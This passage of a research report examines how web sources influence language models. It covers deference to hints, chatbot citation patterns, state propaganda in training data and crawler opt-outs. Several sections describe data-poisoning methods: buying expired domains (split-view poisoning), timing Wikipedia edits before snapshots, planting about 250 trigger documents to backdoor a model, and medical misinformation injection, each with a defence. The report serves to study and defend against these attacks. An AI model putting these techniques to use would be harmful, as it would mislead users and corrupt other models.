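| OLMo-3.1 | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction left most of the deference to sources intact, so a model that has learned to resist users may still accept any claim on a "verified" page. However, in OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did.

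Some of what looks like respect for authority may be a tendency to follow any suggestion. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints from a professor, a friend or the user's dog. The professor had the most influence, but the dog had about as much as the friend. In a further test, the prompt stated how often a predictor was right and which of the four answers it had chosen. If a predictor is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, its choice should change the log-odds of that answer (the logarithm of the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong) by

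$$\Delta = \log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

This is zero when *r* is 25%, because such a predictor is only guessing. If a predictor is never right, the answer it names must be wrong. The table compares how often the models chose the predictor's answer with how often they should have chosen it if they had relied on the stated accuracy.

| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Should choose its answer | Gemma 4 chose it | Qwen 3.5 chose it |
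|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | – | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | 0% | 73% | 79% |
| 25% | 49% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 78% | 96% |

Both models followed a predictor described in the prompt as always wrong. They could use simpler negative information, though. When a professor hinted that an answer was *not* right, they chose it less often. Guo and colleagues also put hints in a mock web page and warned that the page was untrusted, which reduced the hints' effect but did not eliminate it. The models had only about 2 billion weights, and much larger models may handle a predictor's stated accuracy better.

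### The search marketers' argument

Search marketers have long helped companies rank higher on Google, and many now try to get chatbots to mention those companies. Some say training data explains which sites chatbots cite. Common Crawl's January 2026 blog post attributes the idea to Metehan Yesilyurt, a consultant who built a tool for looking up a site's harmonic centrality. Yesilyurt asks whether models gain a "baseline familiarity" with well-linked sites because the crawler favors them, which would lead models to recommend those sites more often.

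The evidence is the overlap Burns noted between the top of Common Crawl's ranking and the sites chatbots cite most. He acknowledged that the sites' genuine authority and success in live search could also explain the overlap, alone or together with heavy representation in training data.

Another figure in the post is more consistent with live search than with training. In preliminary results from the marketer Brie Moreau, AI systems cited sites in first place on Google about 46% to 48% of the time, and those in tenth place about 19% to 20% of the time. However, AI citations may be only loosely connected to Google rankings. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages the OpenAI model retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. About half of those pages belonged to websites that appeared there, so a strong site can do well in both systems with different pages.

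Citations can also change faster than training would explain. Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025), a study by a marketing software company, found that ChatGPT cited Wikipedia in roughly 55% of its responses before September 2025 and in less than 20% by the middle of that month. Reddit fell from nearly 60% to around 10%. Wikipedia's share held steady on Perplexity and Google's AI Mode. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell by 86% within days in August 2026.

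Nobody outside OpenAI knows what caused either drop. The company could have switched to a different model, and the firm behind the 2026 figures warned that the drop it recorded might come from a problem in its data collection. But a model's training data cannot change once the model is in use, so a new way of choosing sources is a simpler explanation than a sudden loss of what the model learned from Wikipedia.

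### Asking the same questions with search switched off

The most direct way to separate the effects of training from those of live search is to test a model on the same questions with and without its search tool. With search off, any site or fact in its answer must come from its weights or from the question.

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, show why citations alone are a poor guide to what shaped an answer. They asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. A version of GPT-4o that could decide when to search never did so, got every answer right and cited nothing. A version built to search gave the same correct answers with about five links each. Counting links would suggest that the second version relied on particular websites for facts that the first had evidently learned in training. It would also miss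 the influence of training on the first version.

Chen and Koudas came closest to the full comparison. They asked the OpenAI model, without search, which brands and websites it would recommend for each of their questions, then compared its answers with what it cited when it could search. Websites it had named from memory for the same question received 47% of its citations. Websites it had named for a different question received 25%, so some of the overlap reflects sites that come up for many questions. At the same search rank, a site the model had named from memory had 1.6 times the odds of being cited as one it hadn't. If an unnamed site had a 20% chance of being cited, a named site at the same rank would have about a 29% chance.

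Familiarity also affected the search. The model wrote a brand's name into its queries in 67% of cases when it had named that brand from memory, and in 11% otherwise. Of its mentions of brands that the user hadn't named, 46% had no support in any page it cited. Some of those names may have come from pages that it read but didn't cite, so 46% probably overestimates the share that came from memory.

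The marketers are therefore partly right that what a model learned in training can affect which sites it cites, but the results do not show that Common Crawl's ranking is the reason. A model's training data contains a lot of text about a large internet provider because newspapers, forums and customers all write about it, and the provider's own website may supply little of that text. In a second set of questions, about specialist software from small companies, a site's link-based authority had no clear effect on citations.

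Testing a model with search switched off cannot separate the effect of a site's authority from the effect of how often it appears in the training data, because authoritative sites also tend to appear often. A fuller test would use a model with public training data, such as OLMo, and change one factor at a time.

| Explanation | Result to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Genuine authority | The model still chooses the site's pages when researchers hide its name and shuffle the results |
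| Success in live search | The site's advantage follows its rank, and disappears with search off |
| Heavy representation in training | With search off, the model names the site more often than equally respected sites with fewer pages in the training data |

Evidence for the last explanation would not show whether the model gave each page extra weight. Only a training experiment that exposed the model to each site equally often could show that.

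## Using trusted sites to change models, and resisting it

People already choose where to publish with AI models in mind, whether to have models describe them correctly or to have them repeat falsehoods. When these efforts have worked, it has usually been because a model received the same text many times or had little else on the subject. A site's reputation has mattered mostly because it helped text get into the training data or search results.

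### Accurate pages about oneself

An artist, museum or company can publish accurate material about itself where crawlers will find it. Herndon and Dryhurst's pictures for the Whitney were an exaggerated version of this. Such a publisher can influence the first three factors in the bookkeeping formula. Links lead crawlers to the page, Wikipedia-like prose helps it pass the filters, and exposures add up when other people repeat the facts in their own words. Without that repetition, a single page may change little. The publisher has much less control over the effect per exposure. A chatbot can also find the same page through live search.

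Whether Common Crawl captures a page's text can depend more on how the page is built than on who owns it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, covers the websites of Glassbridge, a set of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. These sites load their articles with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl doesn't run JavaScript, so it archived the pages without the article text. It would also miss the text of a museum catalogue that loaded this way.

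The Glassbridge sites also carried paid press releases as ordinary text, and some of these did reach a model. DFRLab gave the openings of releases to Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, and it completed one almost word for word. It also supplied the phone numbers and web addresses from company announcements. The model learned these details even though the sites were not authoritative.

File formats can also keep institutions' documents out of training data. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, including government records, scientific papers and digitized library books. When the researchers compared it with the 1,000 most common domains in FineWeb, fewer than 2% of pages overlapped. This is partly because they collected long PDFs, while web crawls mostly pick up ordinary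 web pages, such as the abstract of a paper. Some cultural institutions now offer their collections as bulk downloads, so developers who look for them can get them even if web crawlers miss them.

### When a trusted address no longer holds the same content

Some datasets, such as LAION's image datasets, contain links and captions, and each user downloads the pictures later. If a domain has expired by then, a new owner can put different pictures at the old links, which keep their original captions. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, because the dataset's maker and its users see different things at the same address.

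"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M by spending $60 on expired domains that had hosted them. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought some expired domains, returned only an error message, and logged the visitors. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with.

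Carlini and colleagues then replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model of the same type as CLIP on it. The model put a chosen picture in the wrong category in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter flag a harmless picture, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also searched for signs that anyone had attacked LAION-400M in this way and found none.

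An expired domain stays in the dataset because it was on the list when the list was made, so the attack can work without the model giving more weight to any source.

Under the proposed defence, a dataset's maker publishes a hash, or fingerprint, of each picture, and the download program discards any picture whose hash no longer matches, even if only one pixel has changed. The makers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, adopted this after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. But the check can discard much of a dataset. For one older dataset of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the surviving pictures, though most of those discarded had probably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. A looser fingerprint would keep more of them, but an attacker could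 design pictures to fool it.

Wikipedia has a related weakness. Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the site. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps any that is present when an article is copied. The copying follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to be copied before they are undone. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have placed false edits in 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits, and think that editing limits and account bans would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

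They suggested two checks on sudden edits. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody could time an edit. If editors take an average time Δ to undo a bad edit and the snapshot takes a time *T*, the share of articles this protects is roughly

$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{T}$$

With 2.5 hours for Δ and 24 hours for *T*, this comes to about 90%, provided the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit. The other option is to delay each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving one fifth as many bad edits in the snapshot.

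A day's delay is little trouble for a developer, but the method relies on volunteers. It works less well for articles that few people watch, for languages with few editors, and for gradual changes that each look reasonable.

Most of the web has no such volunteers. Carlini and colleagues call any choice of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best", and mention the alternative of accepting material only if it appears on many different websites. That would make attacks harder, but it would also exclude a museum's record of a painter nobody else has written about. A propaganda network with enough domains could still get its material accepted.

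### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many planted documents it takes to change a language model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. In each planted document, a rare string of characters, the trigger, came before random gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the finished model wrote normally without the trigger but produced gibberish after it.

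The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the planted text made up 0.00016% of the training data. In smaller experiments that trained models to switch from English to German, the number of planted documents again mattered far more than their percentage.

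This result is easy to misread as proof that 250 web pages can change anything a model believes. The trigger appeared nowhere else in the training data, so every document that contained it supported the same response. A well-known fact already has many documents behind it, and a false version has to compete with them. A rough measure of the competition is the planted share of everything the model reads on the subject:

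$$\text{planted share} = \frac{\text{planted documents}}{\text{planted documents} + \text{other documents on the subject}}$$

The table uses invented numbers for the other documents.

| Subject | Other documents | Planted documents | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up trigger | 0 | 250 | 100% |
| A little-known artist | 50 | 250 | 83% |
| The capital of France | 100,000 | 250 | 0.25% |

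Adding more of the web to the dataset doesn't change the first row, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of documents an attacker needs barely grows. But it makes the third row harder to attack, because a larger dataset contains more pages about France. Krestnikov's small models usually favoured a consistent false answer when it made up 60% of the solutions, and an attacker would need 150,000 documents to reach that share in the third row. This is only an illustration, but it shows that changing a famous fact could take far more documents than planting a trigger. The artist in the second row is much easier to attack than the famous fact.

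Souly and colleagues did not test false facts, or whether their triggers would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching behaviour at a rate that depended on how they mixed in the planted documents.

Medical misinformation falls between these extremes because some treatments are far better documented than others. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested its effect by adding false medical text to a training dataset. According to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the false text made up 0.001% of the data, and harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language tests did not change, so a developer relying on those tests would not have detected the problem.

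Most of the medical terms in The Pile appear in papers and abstracts from PubMed, the US government's library of medical research, according to the study's supplement. The names of specific drugs were among the rarest terms. A dataset with plenty of authoritative medical writing may therefore give little protection to a drug that few of the papers discuss.

As a defence, Alber and colleagues checked a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. It also requires an existing database on the subject, so it suits medicine better than facts about a living artist's life.

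### Propaganda published in bulk

Since 2023, a pro-Kremlin group of websites called the Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper Pravda, has republished Russian propaganda. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project named the suspected strategy "LLM grooming" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

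Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. They asked about each claim in three ways, which produced 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of answers, corrected it in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda site, according to United24 Media's *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots*. So at least 95 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a claim had no such link, and the chatbots could have picked up those claims elsewhere.

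An academic reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputes the conclusion, objecting that NewsGuard had not published its full list of prompts and that some were obscure and designed to get around safety filters. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland, repeating each several times. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

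All 34 citations came in response to very specific prompts. Prompts taken from NewsGuard produced 14, and prompts written to match details found only in Pravda's stories produced the other 20. The researchers attribute this to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. If a user asks about an invented incident at a named laboratory, a search may return only pages from the people who invented it.

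Much of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from the choice of questions. The second study was small and ran on a single day, and NewsGuard deliberately chose difficult questions. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids, whether or not its operators intend to. Neither study separated the effects of live search from those of training. NewsGuard used the phrase "retrieved data" in its summary, which suggests that much of the effect came from pages the chatbots had just found. Companies can deal with that by blocking sites from their search tools.

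DFRLab looked for effects in training. The number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab then gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles to see whether it could continue them. A base model has been pretrained but not trained to act as a chatbot, so it continues a text more readily than a chatbot does.

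| Material | In Common Crawl | Could Llama 3.1 continue it? |
|---|---|---|
| An article by the Russian broadcaster RT about "biolabs" in Ukraine | at least 17 copies from 2023 | yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation | nearly 10,000 pages | no |
| Glassbridge articles | blank pages | no |
| English-language Pravda site | about 40,000 pages | mostly too recent to test |

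The model's training data evidently included the RT article, but RT's standing is a poor explanation for how well the model recalled it. The archive held seventeen copies, so the article could have appeared many times in training, and little other reporting covered the subject. The second row shows that thousands of archived pages can leave no trace this test can detect, perhaps because Meta's filters removed them.

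DFRLab says the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models on matters that interest Russia. This is plausible for narrow subjects but seems too strong for widely reported events, since 40,000 pages are a tiny fraction of an archive that adds about two billion each month.

The network has also used other sites' reputations. DFRLab's earlier *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda pages cited as sources in Wikipedia articles. These citations can send readers to the pages, and because Wikipedia is so central to the web, its links could raise a domain's harmonic centrality. If a quality classifier is trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, as the first LLaMA model's was, the Pravda pages could also end up among its examples of good writing.

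The best evidence that bulk publication changes models concerns ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a public training dataset with news that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in the dataset, 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with that news. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

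Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. Most of the text had reached the dataset through copies on other websites, so it had lost any authority the original publisher's address might have given it.

Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2, whose original training data included little Chinese, on Chinese documents. When asked questions in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 documents of scripted news gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. The state controlled the publishers of both kinds of news, so the difference between their effects suggests that the wording mattered.

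Waight and colleagues could not run this experiment on commercial models. Instead, they compared the same models' answers in Chinese and English, and nine human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, each with a largely separate language, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. They acknowledge that these patterns have other possible causes, but together with the training experiment, the patterns are good evidence that state media affects models through its volume.

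Publishing in volume matters most in languages with little other text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media supplied only 0.19% of English pages in FineWeb's 2025 data. In the multilingual version of the dataset, it supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. Blocking state media would leave developers with much less text in those languages, so adding more independent writing would be a better remedy.

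### A disease that a researcher invented

False material can also look like scientific research. In 2024 a researcher, Osmanovic Thunström, made up a disease called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would accept it. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two blog posts about it appeared on 15 March, followed by two preprints (papers posted before other scientists have reviewed them) on 26 April and 6 May. The preprints listed a lead author who did not exist and thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy", so an attentive reader could have recognized that they were fake.

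Chatbots began to describe the disease as real. Osmanovic Thunström said in an interview that she had not expected preprints to count "as seriously" as they did, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. The dates make it doubtful that the preprints explain the earliest case. Microsoft's Copilot was already discussing bixonimania in April 2024, when the first preprint was at most a few days old and may not yet have existed. A few weeks is very little time to train and release a model, so Copilot more likely found the blog posts in a live search and relied on them because there were no other pages about the disease.

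The preprints deceived some people. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited them in a paper that a journal later retracted. The article also quotes a researcher who found that chatbots make more errors when a text reads as if a doctor wrote it. This agrees with the preference for formal writing that other researchers have measured in training.

The preprint server has removed both papers, so new readers and crawlers can no longer find them there. The removal doesn't change models that have already trained on the papers, or delete copies other people have made. Publicity about this hoax probably helps more. Newspapers and magazines have explained it, and it has its own Wikipedia page, so a model that trains on recent text should see many more documents calling the disease fake than real. A planted finding would not be corrected this way if nobody exposed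 it.

### Keeping AI crawlers away

Site owners who don't want to supply training data can add a file called robots.txt that lists the crawlers they want to keep out, but a crawler can ignore it. Owners can also set their servers to refuse a crawler, or forbid AI training in their terms of use. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, recommends thirteen such techniques in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*.

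News publishers block AI crawlers far more often than most sites do. *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports on a study of almost 100 leading British and American news sites. *State of Web Access 2026* (Zyte, 2026), from a company that sells web-scraping services, covers 11,100 sites of all kinds.

| Sites | Share that block at least one AI crawler by name |
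|---|---|
| Leading British and American news sites (training crawlers only) | 79% |
| Newspapers in Zyte's sample | 64% |
| Publishing | 49% |
| Retail | 30% |
| Visual art | 24% |
| All sites in Zyte's sample | 12.7% |

Another 27.2% of Zyte's sites block all crawlers without naming any. In the news study, 75% of sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, more than any other, and 62% blocked OpenAI's training crawler, according to Search Engine Journal. The same study found that 71% also block at least one crawler that fetches pages while a chatbot is answering. Those sites may lose citations as well as influence on training.

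Most unreliable sites don't block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If a crawler would otherwise collect 90 reputable news pages for every 10 misleading ones, and every site that bars any AI crawler bars this one, it would collect 36 reputable pages and about 9 misleading ones. The reputable share would fall from 90% to 80%. The effect on any single crawler should be smaller, because a site that bars one crawler may admit another.

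Li, Haider and colleagues have measured something like this in state-funded news. They separated outlets whose government controls the editors from editorially independent ones, such as the BBC. In the English part of FineWeb, controlled outlets supplied 39% of the pages from state-funded outlets in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The share jumped after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold and the number from controlled outlets changed much less. They attribute this to publishers opting out.

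Part of the overall rise depends on how outlets are labelled. The study applied 2025 labels to every year, and these count the American broadcaster Voice of America as controlled, while earlier labels did not. With labels from 2022, the share still rose from 33% to 82%. The figures show that blocking can quickly change which outlets represent a particular kind of source in the dataset, but state media is a small part of the English web, so they are not evidence that the whole dataset became less reliable.

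Opt-outs by websites have so far hurt models more in some subjects than in others. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models with 1.5 billion weights, trained with and without the sites that opt out. As of January 2025, leaving those sites out made almost no difference to general knowledge, but leaving out the major publishers made the models worse at biomedicine. General facts appear on many sites, while a specialist journal may be the only good source for its findings.

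Content from a site that blocks crawlers can also still reach training data. A dataset such as FineWeb includes crawls going back to 2013, so it may still contain a decade of older articles from a newspaper that blocked crawlers in 2024. Other sites may quote or copy the newspaper's new articles. A museum that blocks every AI crawler would keep its catalogue out of later crawls, but models would still learn about its artists from auction houses, fans and others who write about them.

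### Knowing where a text came from

Developers can defend themselves better if they record where each document came from. They can then remove a source that turns out to be false, or limit how often a model trains on it. Langlais and colleagues kept the web address and licence for the vast majority of *Common Corpus*. Li, Haider and colleagues could carry out their audit only because FineWeb keeps each page's address.

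The amount of work depends on how strict the developer is. Keeping each document's web address takes almost no effort. Langlais and colleagues did much more work to check that each document was free to use, including researching when authors had died, and correcting errors in scanned books added to it. Their dataset has about two trillion tokens, while recent models such as Qwen 3 were trained on 36 trillion. Two small models trained on the dataset did about as well as others of their size, but no one has tested the approach on a large commercial model.

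A provenance record also doesn't show whether a text is true. It would trace a false article to a Pravda site, but the developer would still need to know what Pravda is. NewsGuard warned, according to Techdirt, that the network keeps adding domains and that its claims spread through other sites, so a list of banned addresses soon goes out of date. In Waight and colleagues' dataset, a filter that removed every known government and news domain would have missed 88% of the matching documents.

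Comparing text works better against copies than checking web addresses. Waight and colleagues found copies of propaganda by searching for long shared sequences of words, wherever a document came from. A developer could do the same with known propaganda before training. This takes more computing than checking addresses and requires a collection of the propaganda to search for. It can also flag honest journalism that quotes a government statement at length.

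Once a model has finished training, it is harder to trace its answers back to documents. DFRLab's method, which gives the model an opening sentence to continue, needs no access to the training data, but it works best on base models, and companies release few large ones. Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, so testing it could reveal little about the Pravda network. Waight and colleagues gave commercial chatbots a similar test, using the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from Chinese state media. The chatbots completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

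Both tests detect text that a model can repeat. They would miss a claim that the model had learned from many differently worded articles, which is how models learn most facts. Methods that estimate each document's influence on an answer could in principle find such claims, but they are unreliable and require the training data and a lot of computing.

Finding the source doesn't remove its effect. DFRLab says only a complete and very expensive retraining can do that. This may be too pessimistic. Clean training slowly weakened the triggers in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and further training on new examples reversed the preference for newspapers that Li, Cao and colleagues found. Neither result shows that a developer can erase one false claim from a large model without harming the rest, so catching a planted document before training is still much cheaper than catching it after.
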